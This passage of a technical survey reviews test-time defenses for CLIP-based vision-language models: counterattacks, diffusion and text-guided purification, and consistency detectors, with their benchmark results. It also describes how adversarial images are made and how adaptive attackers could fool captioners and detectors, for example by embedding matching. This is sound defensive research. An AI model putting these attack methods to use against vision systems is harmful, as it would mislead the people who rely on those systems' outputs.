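Here f is CLIP's image encoder, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The idea is that a successful attack has moved the embedding into a bad region, so moving it out should help. Xing and colleagues kept the counterattack small, although it doesn't need to be invisible because only the model processes the result.

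The search starts from random noise and takes two PGD steps in the main test. It could not start from the unchanged image, because at δ = 0 the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction. TTC then averages the starting noise and the perturbation after each step, with weights

wⱼ = exp(β · j) / Σᵢ exp(β · i)

where j is the number of the step and β is 2. The starting noise gets a weight of 1.6%, the perturbation after one step 11.7%, and the perturbation after two steps 86.7%.

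Pushing a clean image away from its embedding can only do harm, so TTC first tests whether to act. It adds the starting noise n to the image and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

τ = ‖ f(x + n) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ f(x) ‖

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC adds only the noise and stops. A smaller value means that the image is suspiciously stable, so TTC goes ahead with the counterattack. Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which they call "false stability". They argue that PGD has already pushed the image in the direction the encoder reacts to most, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction because it spreads over all directions.

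VALD's first check relies on the opposite pattern, treating an image as suspicious if cropping, masking, blur or compression moves its embedding a lot. The two findings are compatible, since Xing and colleagues also found that stronger noise moves attacked embeddings disproportionately far, and blur or compression may act more like strong noise. But a defender who changes the type or strength of the alteration has to check whether a large or small shift indicates an attack, as well as where to set the threshold.

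The threshold trades robust accuracy against clean accuracy. These are averages over 16 datasets, with 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255:

| Threshold for τ | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.56% | 61.63% |
| 0.1 | 18.14% | 61.46% |
| 0.2 | 39.17% | 59.75% |
| 0.3 | 43.89% | 54.18% |
| 0.4 | 44.52% | 47.75% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the test still leaves many attacked images unrepaired. Raising it to 0.4 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.75% to 52.36%.

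### Distance without direction

TTC's objective scores a counterattack by how far it moves the image's embedding, regardless of whether it moves toward the correct class. Suppose an attack has moved a cat photo's embedding toward "dog". A counterattack that moves it back to "cat" scores the same as one that moves it an equal distance to "car". Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, name this as one of TTC's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it requires.

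For a small perturbation δ, the embedding changes by roughly J · δ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. Because J · δ and −J · δ have the same length, TTC does not, to a first approximation, favor undoing the attacker's perturbation over extending it. Which of the two it does depends only on the random start and the encoder's curvature.

TTC still works far better than random noise of the same strength, which raised robust accuracy only from 2.70% to 3.86%, compared with 39.17% for TTC. This suggests that the optimized direction often helps. Perhaps an attacked image sits in a narrow region from which most large movements lead back to ordinary embeddings.

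### Pulling toward the nearest class text

Class names offer a direction. Xing and colleagues adapted two older defenses to CLIP that use them, and compared both with TTC.

Anti-adversary takes two steps that pull each image toward the class text it already matches best. After an attack, this usually strengthens the wrong class, and robust accuracy was only 12.01%.

It also reduced clean accuracy, from 61.51% to 57.35%. The likely reason is that similar classes have similar text embeddings, so pulling a correctly classified image toward its own class may raise its similarity to a neighboring class even more. The largest loss was on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, where clean accuracy fell from 52.02% to 36.21%, although noise alone did not reduce it.

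Hedge Defense takes 20 steps that raise the loss for all classes at once, so it doesn't have to choose one. Its inventors had found that the loss surface is smoother around the correct class, which means that class's loss should rise least. But they designed the method for adversarially trained models, and ordinary CLIP is not one. Hedge Defense's robust accuracy was 13.81%, hardly better than Anti-adversary's.

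### A soft anchor and a rival to avoid

In October 2025, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, combined TTC with a more careful use of the class texts. They had observed that TTC's repaired embeddings often drift toward the strongest wrong class. Their method, SCC, tries to improve the choice of text before pulling toward it:

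1. It runs a short counterattack like TTC's on the image, to weaken the attack. This warm-up takes five steps.
2. It makes slightly altered views of the result, using horizontal flips and weak noise, and averages CLIP's predictions for them.
3. It sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum. The temperature T is 0.5, so this means squaring.
4. It adds up all the class text embeddings, each multiplied by its sharpened probability. The sum is the text anchor.
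5. It computes a new counterattack on the original input, pulling the embedding toward the anchor and away from the strongest rival class.
6. It averages CLIP's scores over two views of the repaired image to get the final prediction.

The counterattack in step 5 maximizes

λ · [ f(x + δ) · t_soft − maxₖ f(x + δ) · tₖ ] + ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖²

where t_soft is the anchor, tₖ is the text embedding of class k, and k runs over every class except the one with the highest probability. The last term comes from TTC, and λ is 4.

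The table shows steps 2 and 3 for the cat photo, using invented predictions. In one case the warm-up has moved the true class back to first place, and in the other "dog" still ranks first.

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat leads: average prediction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Squared | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Sharpened | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Dog leads: average prediction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
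| Squared | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Sharpened | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

When "cat" leads, the strongest rival is probably "dog". Subtracting the rival's similarity from the anchor's gives

0.66 · s(cat) + 0.24 · s(dog) + 0.11 · s(car) − s(dog) = 0.66 · s(cat) − 0.76 · s(dog) + 0.11 · s(car)

where s is the similarity between the image and the class text. The counterattack pulls toward "cat" and pushes away from "dog", as it should. When "dog" leads, the rival is probably "cat", and the same calculation gives

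0.66 · s(dog) − 0.76 · s(cat) + 0.11 · s(car)

Now SCC pushes the image away from its true class, because the anchor still contains some "cat" but the rival term more than cancels it. The class names are clean in both cases, but their weights come from predictions about the attacked image, so the attacker can still influence the direction of the counterattack.

Liu and colleagues prove that small steps increase the margin between the anchor and the strongest rival. The proof holds for whichever class leads, so it offers no protection when the wrong class leads.

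SCC also needs a fixed list of classes, which a chat model that answers open questions doesn't have. The user's query could replace the list only if it described the image.

### How much the text contributes

The table shows averages over the same 16 datasets. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) both ran for 10 steps against CLIP without any defense.

| Method | PGD, 1/255 | CW, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | Clean accuracy |
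|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | 2.70% | 3.54% | 0.09% | 61.51% |
| Anti-adversary | 12.01% | 13.17% | 0.53% | 57.35% |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81% | 14.45% | 1.19% | 56.62% |
| Average over nine flipped or cropped views | 33.28% | 32.85% | 7.79% | 61.79% |
| TTC | 39.17% | 38.17% | 20.63% | 59.75% |
| SCC | 51.68% | 49.42% | 27.88% | 60.21% |

SCC has the highest robust accuracy in every column and costs little clean accuracy. But much of its advantage over TTC comes from averaging over views. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately against PGD at 1/255:

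| Text anchor and rival | Several views | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 39.18% |
| Yes | No | 39.76% |
| No | Yes | 48.01% |
| Yes | Yes | 51.68% |

The text adds 3.7 points with the views but only 0.6 without them, probably because the true class ranks first more often when predictions are averaged. A defender who adds text guidance to a counterattack should therefore first improve the predictions that select the text.

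To measure how much wrong anchors reduce accuracy, Liu and colleagues let SCC use CLIP's predictions for the clean images, which a real defender would not have. Average robust accuracy rose only to 53.62%, and they conclude that SCC comes close to its upper bound. But the effect varied widely across datasets. On CIFAR-10 and PCAM, a dataset of tissue samples, the clean predictions lowered robust accuracy by 11 and 22 points, so they cannot be an upper bound. On the other 14 datasets, they raised the average from 49.8% to 54.4%, with the largest gain on Food101, from 65.39% to 81.57%.

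The anchor also depends on how well the model encodes the class names. On six medical datasets attacked at 1/255, SCC reached 13.32% robust accuracy with ordinary CLIP and 34.00% with BioMedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and texts. Ordinary CLIP's accuracy on clean medical images is low even without the defense, but SCC also preserved a smaller share of it under attack, 60% compared with 76% for BioMedCLIP.

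Counterattacks take much less time than generating pictures or captions. Su and Balogh measured 20.7 seconds per 1,000 images for TTC on an RTX A6000, and 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone. Liu and colleagues report that SCC takes only 4% longer than TTC. That figure seems too low, because SCC's warm-up alone takes more gradient steps than TTC's whole counterattack, so a defender should measure the time before relying on it.

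### Later counterattacks and the choice of strength

TTC's best number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know. For the tests at 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the number from two to five, and clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 34.00% on ImageNet and from 87.44% to 64.70% on a dataset of pet breeds. They recommend at most three steps if the attack is unknown. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which corrects embeddings instead of pixels, also reports that one fixed correction strength cannot both preserve clean accuracy and reverse attacks of every size.

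Two successors to TTC adjust the strength for each image. Neither uses text to steer the counterattack.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (*Diversifying Counterattacks*, 2025) argue that TTC explores too little because it follows the gradient of a goal that differs from the attacker's. At every step, their method, DOC, adds a random direction perpendicular to the gradient and keeps part of the direction from previous steps. Against PGD at 4/255, this change alone raised average robust accuracy on the 16 datasets from 21.43% to 31.83%.

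DOC also replaces TTC's yes-or-no test with a gradual weight, based on the average cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of several noisy copies. This raised clean accuracy from 55.66% to 58.23%. The sign is worth checking before implementing it, because the paper's explanation and formula conflict. Jiang and colleagues write that a large change under noise suggests an attack, but their formula weakens the counterattack as the change grows, which is consistent with TTC's test.

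In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) give each view of the image its own counterattack. Their method, MAC, uses two views, the original and one altered copy. It alters each view again and makes that view's counterattack stronger the further its embedding moves, which follows VALD's pattern instead of TTC's. It then averages the similarities of the two repaired views.

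Kim and Um used a harder test, with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 on ten datasets. MAC reached a robust accuracy of 45.2%, and TTC reached 6.8%. They ran TTC with its default settings, probably two steps instead of five, which may explain some of the difference. Among the attacks that did not take the defense into account, MAC's robust accuracy was lowest, at 21.3%, against DI²-FGSM, which randomly transforms the image while computing the perturbation. M-Attack exploited the same weakness in VALD.

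Kim and Um also repeated the 10-step test at 4/255 on five datasets that the other papers share, so the published values allow a rough comparison:

| Method | Text steers the repair | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Attacks in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | – | 0.2% | 67.1% | – |
| TTC | No | 23.9% | 64.4% | PGD, CW |
| SCC | Yes | 33.1% | 65.6% | PGD, CW |
| DOC | No | 34.2% | 65.1% | PGD, CW, AutoAttack |
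| MAC | No | 36.8% | 66.6% | PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DI²-FGSM |

SCC performs slightly worse than two methods that do not use a text anchor. Text guidance is one way to improve a counterattack, but on this evidence it is not the most effective. Nobody seems to have combined SCC's anchor with DOC's search or MAC's weights, which would be the natural next experiment.

MAC's robust accuracy was 47.4% against AutoAttack, slightly higher than against PGD. Although AutoAttack is known as a demanding test, its extra strength made no difference here because it targeted undefended CLIP, which PGD already defeats completely. Liu and colleagues describe their PGD and CW tests as including adaptive attacks, but their attacker has no access to the repair step. No attacker in these tables has that access. When Kim and Um optimized an attack against MAC itself, its robust accuracy fell to 17.5%.

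More recent defenses with text anchors try to make the anchor independent of the image. The defense by Wang and colleagues uses the phrase "a white teapot" for every input, so an attacker cannot cause the wrong text to be selected. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) also begins with a fixed anchor and uses it to filter noise out of the image. It then adjusts the text prompt using the filtered image. After that, the prompt is no longer clean text, because any remnant of the attack can affect it.

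### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

On PCAM, SCC classified 69.99% of attacked images correctly but only 54.41% of clean ones. A repair should at best restore the model's accuracy from before the attack, so the additional accuracy must come from the attack.

An untargeted attack uses the correct label to move the image away from it, so the perturbation contains information about that label. PCAM has only two classes, so moving away from one means moving toward the other. A counterattack that reverses this movement therefore produces the correct answer, even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without any attack. Undefended CLIP classifies 52.02% of PCAM's clean images correctly, hardly better than guessing.

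The effect is much larger in ATAC, which uses no text for its correction. It compares the embedding of the original image with those of a flipped copy and four rotated copies. If the embeddings all shift in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding by seven times the average shift. The formula in the paper points away from the copies, presumably because of a sign error. Su and Balogh report an average robust accuracy of 80.94% on 13 datasets against PGD at 4/255. Clean accuracy on the same datasets averages about 60%. On Country211, where the task is to guess the country where a photo was taken, ATAC was right for 65.55% of attacked photos and 16.45% of clean ones.

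Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, but report that it still beats other defenses against attacks without this flaw. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, found the same effect with a similar method, DBD. DBD averages the shifts over a wider range of alterations, including compression and blur. It classified attacked images better than clean ones on all 15 datasets.

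These accuracies overstate the protection a defender would get. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to perturb an image that CLIP already misclassifies, but the benchmarks include attacks on those images and count each one that the repair happens to correct. A targeted attacker optimizes toward a chosen class, so the perturbation probably contains less information about the true class. For SCC the visible effect is small, since leaving out PCAM lowers average accuracy only from 51.7% to 50.5%. A fairer test would include only images that CLIP classified correctly before the attack and report the share that the repair restores.

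## Purifying the image or its embedding with text guidance

Purification tries to remove the attacker's perturbation, whereas a counterattack adds a second one on top of it. Most purifiers redraw the image with a generative model and pass the result to the protected model, while MirrorCheck generates an image only for comparison. Some purifiers also give the generative model text, and how much this helps depends on where the text comes from.

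### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which most later purifiers build on or compare themselves with. It uses a diffusion model trained on clean images and has two steps:

1. It mixes the input image x with Gaussian noise n, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · n. The factor α falls from 1 toward 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises.
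2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier receives the result.

Suppose α is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the diffusion model, as is usual. On the 0 to 255 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 57 levels. An attack with a budget of 4/255 shrinks to at most 3.6 levels, so the noise hides it. Large shapes survive because the noise averages out over the many pixels they cover. The model then fills in fine detail like that in the clean images it was trained on.

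Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise is added, but the noise also erases the images' content. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the diffusion time t*. Because it is never smaller than the perturbation, it bounds the damage from adding noise but does not prove that purification brings the image closer to the original.

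Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off with their purifier, OSCP, in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*. They perturbed 500 ImageNet photos with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 to fool a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Noise level t* (out of 1,000) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.4% | 81.2% |
| 60 | 56.0% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 81.2% |
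| 200 | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| 250 | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Up to a level of 100, robustness improves with no loss on clean images. Raising the level from 200 to 250 adds 2.0 points on attacked images but loses 2.6 on clean ones, which is a poor tradeoff if attacks are rare.

Purification does not restore the original image. Lei and colleagues compared images using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that is 0 for identical images. On average, attacked photos differed from the originals by 0.155, and photos purified with DiffPure by 0.262. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and similarly concludes that they mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation and seldom reverse it. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the protection comes mainly from randomness, since the attacker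 cannot predict which noise the defender will draw.

An attacker can account for a defense's randomness by averaging over many random draws, so older reports of robust accuracy are doubtful. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier tests of DiffPure used flawed gradients or too few steps and samples. In *TARO* (2026), an attack that spreads its changes over smooth, low-frequency patterns reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

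### What gets lost

Purification damages small print more than large objects. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) purified images before giving them to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, which then answered questions from TextVQA, a benchmark about writing in photos. A purifier called DC normally shrinks each image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model expects. With this resizing, accuracy on clean photos fell by 35.7 points. When they ran a faster version of DC on overlapping tiles at full resolution, accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

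The 4.0-point loss depends on how the defender combines several random purifications of one photo. It came from a majority vote over 20 purifications, and averaging the scores of four instead raised it to 10.8 points.

DC can still be worth using despite this drawback. In a second test, the model had to choose one of five products on a web page, and the attacker had changed the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible amount. DC kept accuracy at 85.0% on 60 attacked pages. JPEG compression, coarser colors and simple noise kept it at 40.0% or less when set to do no more harm on clean pages than DC did. The attackers in this comparison did not know about the purifier, though they had prepared for the compression and resizing that websites apply.

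A defender can also reduce the loss by adding only as much noise as an image needs. DiffCAP, from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), keeps adding noise until the embeddings of two successive noisy versions are nearly the same. It caused no measurable loss in the TextVQA test. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) instead uses the attacked image as a guide during denoising to keep the result close to it. This preserves layout and color, but the guide also contains the perturbation.

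None of these purifiers uses text. A text-conditioned diffusion model receives an embedding of the text at every denoising step, which steers it toward images that match the text. If the noise has left a shape that could be a truck or a ship, the word "truck" can lead the model to reconstruct a truck, but it cannot restore lost details that the text doesn't mention, such as the phone number on the truck's door.

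### Steering the denoising with a caption

Singh and Subramanyam (2023), in *Language Guided Adversarial Purification*, describe their method, LGAP, as the first purifier to use language. It protects an ordinary image classifier:

1. The captioning model BLIP describes the input image, attacked or not.
2. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, and LGAP adds noise to that array.
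3. A pretrained latent diffusion model, which works on such arrays, removes the noise with the caption as its text condition.
4. A decoder turns the result back into an image for the classifier.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Singh and Subramanyam also fine-tuned the classifier on purified clean images so that it could adapt to the changes the purifier makes. They did not have to train the diffusion model or BLIP.

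The method depends on the caption being right. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels an attacked picture of a truck as "ship". BLIP's caption for the attacked picture differs from its caption for the clean one but still contains the word "truck". The attacker computed the perturbation from the classifier's gradient, and BLIP has a different architecture and training data, so a small perturbation may not affect it in the same way.

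The table shows LGAP's results. The BPDA attack runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. The version with averaging uses the mean of the gradients from several random runs.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD on the classifier alone | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | BPDA | 90.3% | 62.6% |
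| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | BPDA, 40 steps, with averaging | 90.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD on the classifier alone | 58.7% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD on the classifier alone, 10 steps | 69.1% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | BPDA, 40 steps | 69.1% | 45.3% |

LGAP clearly improves robust accuracy, which was zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without a defense. Singh and Subramanyam report no test of the same purifier without a caption, so the caption's contribution is unknown. A rough comparison with DiffPure, which uses no text, is discouraging. Lei and colleagues tested DiffPure against AutoAttack with the same budget and the same type of classifier, and measured a robust accuracy of 73.0% and a clean accuracy of 75.8%. Both are well above LGAP's, although the two tests used different images and diffusion models.

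The BPDA rows probably overstate the defenses' robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA works badly on diffusion purifiers because it computes a poor gradient, treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged when it alters even clean images considerably. This approximation also leaves the captioner out of the gradient, and the attacker didn't try to change the caption in any of these attacks.

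### When the attacker fools the captioner too

Attacks can also fool BLIP, as the MirrorCheck tests showed. If BLIP described the avocado armchair as a sports car, LGAP would steer the denoising toward a sports car. The more noise the defender adds to remove the perturbation, the less of the armchair remains to counteract the wrong caption, and with enough noise the purifier would complete the attack.

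An attacker who knows the method could optimize one perturbation to fool both the classifier and the captioner. This is harder than fooling one model, unless the defended model is itself a captioner or shares its image encoder with one, as is likely in a chat system.

Lei and colleagues avoided text guidance for this reason, citing earlier attacks on captioning models. Their method, OSCP, guides the denoising with a line drawing of the input's edges, computed by the Canny edge detector. The detector is a fixed algorithm with no trained weights, so it has no learned weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. The edges still come from the attacked image, but changing pixel values by a few levels seldom creates or removes a strong outline.

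On 500 photos attacked at 4/255, edge guidance raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0% and robust accuracy from 72.4% to 73.2%, a gain of four photos. OSCP also trains its diffusion model on attacked images and denoises in a single step, which takes about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure. With both changes, robust accuracy reached 75.0%.

### CoDefend and the fixed instruction

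A defender can avoid this weakness by using the same text for every image. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on pairs of attacked and clean images. The instruction is always to remove the adversarial noise and preserve the original details.

The instruction does little by itself. When Zhu and colleagues gave it to the original InstructPix2Pix, the edited pictures had an average feature similarity of 0.50 to the clean originals. After fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.84. The instruction is the same for every image, so it contains no information about any particular one, and the model must have learned the repair from the image pairs. Fine-tuning with another phrase would probably have worked equally well.

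CoDefend's second part adds a short prefix before the question. Zhu and colleagues searched for prefixes that made BLIP and BLIP-2 answer correctly about purified images. They used gradients to guide the search, which replaced one word at a time. They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 7B to write such a prefix for any new question. The published algorithm also lists the purified image as an input to this step, but the training objective uses only the question.

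The main experiment mixed images from all the attacks, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing. Purification reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 74–100% to 0%. DiffPure also reduced it to 0%, so these attacks are easy to break, and the quality of the model's answers after purification is the better measure.

The paper does not give the sizes of its test sets, but its percentages for the main test fit sets of 18 to 32 images. In that test, the prefix improved question answering in five of seven cases, and four of those improvements correspond to a single image each.

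A second test is more informative. The purifier had trained only on Attack-Bard, the black-box attack from the PIP tests. VLAttack and BSA are untargeted attacks, and AttackVLM is the targeted attack from the MirrorCheck tests. The percentages are the shares of questions answered correctly, and they are consistent with 119 to 151 images per row.

| Model and attack | No defense | DiffPure | CoDefend, purifier only | CoDefend, with prefix |
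|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| BLIP, AttackVLM | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |
| BLIP-2, Attack-Bard | 23.1% | 52.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| BLIP-2, AttackVLM | 37.1% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, Attack-Bard | 33.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 76.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, AttackVLM | 66.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The purifier helps in every row, though sometimes by only two points. The prefix lowers BLIP's accuracy by six to eight points on all three attacks and cancels the purifier's entire gain on VLAttack. A defender should therefore test the two parts separately and may do better without the prefix.

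Zhu and colleagues scored captions for similarity in meaning on a scale up to 100. With BLIP-2 under AttackVLM, the score rose from 64.9 without a defense to 78.4 with DiffPure, 83.3 with CoDefend's purifier and 84.1 with the prefix added. With BLIP, captions barely improved under the two untargeted attacks. Under VLAttack, the score fell slightly, from 77.1 without a defense to 76.6 with the purifier.

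CoDefend's purifier degrades clean images less than DiffPure does. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 95.1 to 91.0 with CoDefend and to 79.5 with DiffPure. However, CoDefend had the advantage of being trained on attacked images, while DiffPure used its standard ImageNet settings. The tests included no attacks designed to defeat either defense.

### CLIPure and the typical embedding

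CLIPure, published in February 2025, purifies the embedding that CLIP computes from the image and leaves the pixels unchanged. It then classifies the purified embedding against the class names as usual. This avoids the loss of fine detail that comes from redrawing the image, and it needs no new training.

The method needs a likelihood model, a function log p(z) that is high for embeddings typical of clean images and low for unusual ones. Purification moves an embedding z toward higher likelihood, which helps only if attacked embeddings score clearly lower than clean ones. CLIPure measured the gap between the clean and attacked distributions and found it several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space, which was its main argument for purifying embeddings.

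They built two versions. Both use the embedding t̄ of a generic template, "a photo of a.", with the class name left out:

- **The diffusion version** uses the DiffusionPrior, the part of the image generator DALL-E 2 that produces CLIP image embeddings from text embeddings. CLIPure adds noise to z, asks the DiffusionPrior to predict that noise given t̄, and takes the negative squared error of the prediction as log p(z). The better the model predicts the noise, the more typical the embedding.
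- **The cosine version** uses no generative model. It takes the cosine similarity between z and t̄ as log p(z), so an embedding counts as typical if it resembles "a photo of a."

CLIP compares directions and ignores lengths, so CLIPure changes only the direction. It splits z into its length r and a vector u of length 1, then repeats

u ← u + η · ∂ log p(z) / ∂u, followed by z ← r · u

and scales u back to length 1 before the next step. The main tests used 10 steps with a step size η of 30. When the developers updated z directly, without separating length and direction, they struggled to get robust accuracy on ImageNet above 10%.

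The table gives the accuracies as first reported, but the developers later disclosed an error in the attack code that had inflated the robust accuracies.

| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CLIP, no defense | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffPure | 90.1% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CLIPure, diffusion | 95.2% | 88.0% |
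| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CLIPure, cosine | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | CLIP, no defense | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DiffPure | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | CLIPure, diffusion | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | CLIPure, cosine | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| Average of 13 datasets, 4/255 | CLIP, no defense | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of 13 datasets, 4/255 | FARE (retrained encoder) | 61.1% | 32.4% |
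| Average of 13 datasets, 4/255 | CLIPure, diffusion | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| Average of 13 datasets, 4/255 | CLIPure, cosine | 73.2% | 67.4% |

These results would have been remarkable if they had held up, especially for the cosine version, which takes only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone, compared with about 6,000 times for DiffPure. But there was already a sign of trouble on Stanford Cars, where the diffusion version scored 65.9% against attacks at 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255, although a larger budget should only help the attacker.

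### Why the cosine version barely changes the answer

Clean accuracy hardly changed because of the geometry of the update. The developers prove in their correction that the gradient of a cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding. With a step size of 30 and an embedding of length 1, a single step therefore turns the embedding by almost 90 degrees and usually overshoots the template, and the next step turns it back.

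Suppose an image's embedding starts with a similarity of 0.2 to the template, which is an angle of 78 degrees. Under the update rule, the first step moves it past the template to 10 degrees on the far side, and the second moves it back to 69 degrees on the near side. After ten steps, it has swung back and forth and is at 58 degrees, fairly close to where it began.

It also never leaves the plane that contains the original embedding z₀ and the template t̄. After ten steps in this example, with all vectors at length 1, it equals about 0.87 · z₀ + 0.35 · t̄. The score of class k is therefore

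0.87 · (z₀ · tₖ) + 0.35 · (t̄ · tₖ)

where tₖ is the text embedding of the class. The second term does not depend on what the image shows, except through the weight in front of it. If "cat" and "dog" are about equally similar to "a photo of a.", an attacked cat photo that scored higher for "dog" before purification still does so afterward. The generic text can only make up for small differences between classes.

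The diffusion version does not have this limit, because the DiffusionPrior has learned which embeddings real images produce and can move z in any direction. In one published example, the label for an attacked photo of a valley changes from "stupa" (a Buddhist monument) to "mountain" and then to "valley" during purification. But a likelihood model favors typical embeddings, and a well-made attack may produce one. If the attacked photo's embedding is already typical of stupa photos, increasing its likelihood need not move it back toward "valley".

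### Text about this image or about images in general

The methods differ in what their text can contribute and in who controls it:

| Method | Text | What it describes | Can an image-only attacker influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGAP | BLIP's caption | This image | Yes |
| CoDefend, purifier | Fixed instruction | The task | No |
| CoDefend, prefix | Prefix written for the question | How to answer | No, if it depends only on the question |
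| CLIPure | "a photo of a." | Images in general | No |

Only LGAP's text indicates whether the image shows, say, a truck or a ship, and it is also the only text an attacker can change by altering the image. An attacker can't change the fixed texts this way because they contain nothing about the image, so the knowledge needed for the repair must come from elsewhere, such as CoDefend's training pairs or CLIPure's DiffusionPrior. The counterattack SCC falls in between because its class names are fixed but the attacked image affects their weights.

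The user's query could avoid this problem when it describes the image, but none of these purifiers uses it to guide the denoising. For example, "What is written on the truck?" could replace BLIP's caption in LGAP without any change to the diffusion model. However, users also ask about things that are not in the image. At a high noise level, a purifier guided by "Is there a truck?" might add a truck to an image that has none, so an experiment with query guidance should include clean images paired with questions whose correct answer is no.

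## Testing detectors against attackers who optimize for consistency

In most detection tests so far, the attacker did not know that a detector existed. An attacker who does know must find an image that makes the model give the wrong output while keeping the consistency score on the clean side of the threshold. MirrorCheck, which compares the input with a picture generated from the model's caption, is the most useful example because it both argues that these goals conflict and tests the claim.

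### Do the two goals conflict?

Fares and colleagues reason that a successful attack has to move the caption far from the truth, for example from an armchair to a sports car. The generator then draws a sports car, and the attacked photo must resemble that drawing to pass the check. But the photo still shows an armchair, because the budget allows only slight changes. Passing the check requires a small change of meaning, so they expect that an attacker typically cannot both pass it and move the caption far enough.

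MirrorCheck uses encoders, not a person, to compare the input photo with an image generated from the model's output text, and these encoders can be fooled just like the protected model. To pass the check when the target text describes a sports car, the attacker only has to give the photo an embedding close to that of a sports car picture. If the protected model and the detector use similar encoders, one perturbation fools both. This is why attackers who didn't know about MirrorCheck still beat it when it used ViT-B/32.

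The transfer attack by Zhao and colleagues matches features in this way. With ViT-B/32, slightly altered photos of other subjects had an average similarity of 0.302 to the target text, almost as high as the 0.313 for pictures generated from that text. Each attacked photo took about 0.6 seconds to compute. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a 2026 paper, aligns embeddings in a similar way to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

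Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how closely an attacker can make a photo match such a picture in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*. Their attack, CrossFire, resembles the transfer attack by Zhao and colleagues and matches the photo to a picture generated from the text "A huge tiger". They tested it on 100 ImageNet photos with full access to the encoder, ImageBind, which embeds images, text and sound in one space. They counted the attack as successful if a language model's text about the photo mentioned a tiger. The last column shows results for an older attack that matches the photo directly to the target text.

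| Perturbation budget | CrossFire: similarity to the tiger picture | CrossFire: success | Older attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|
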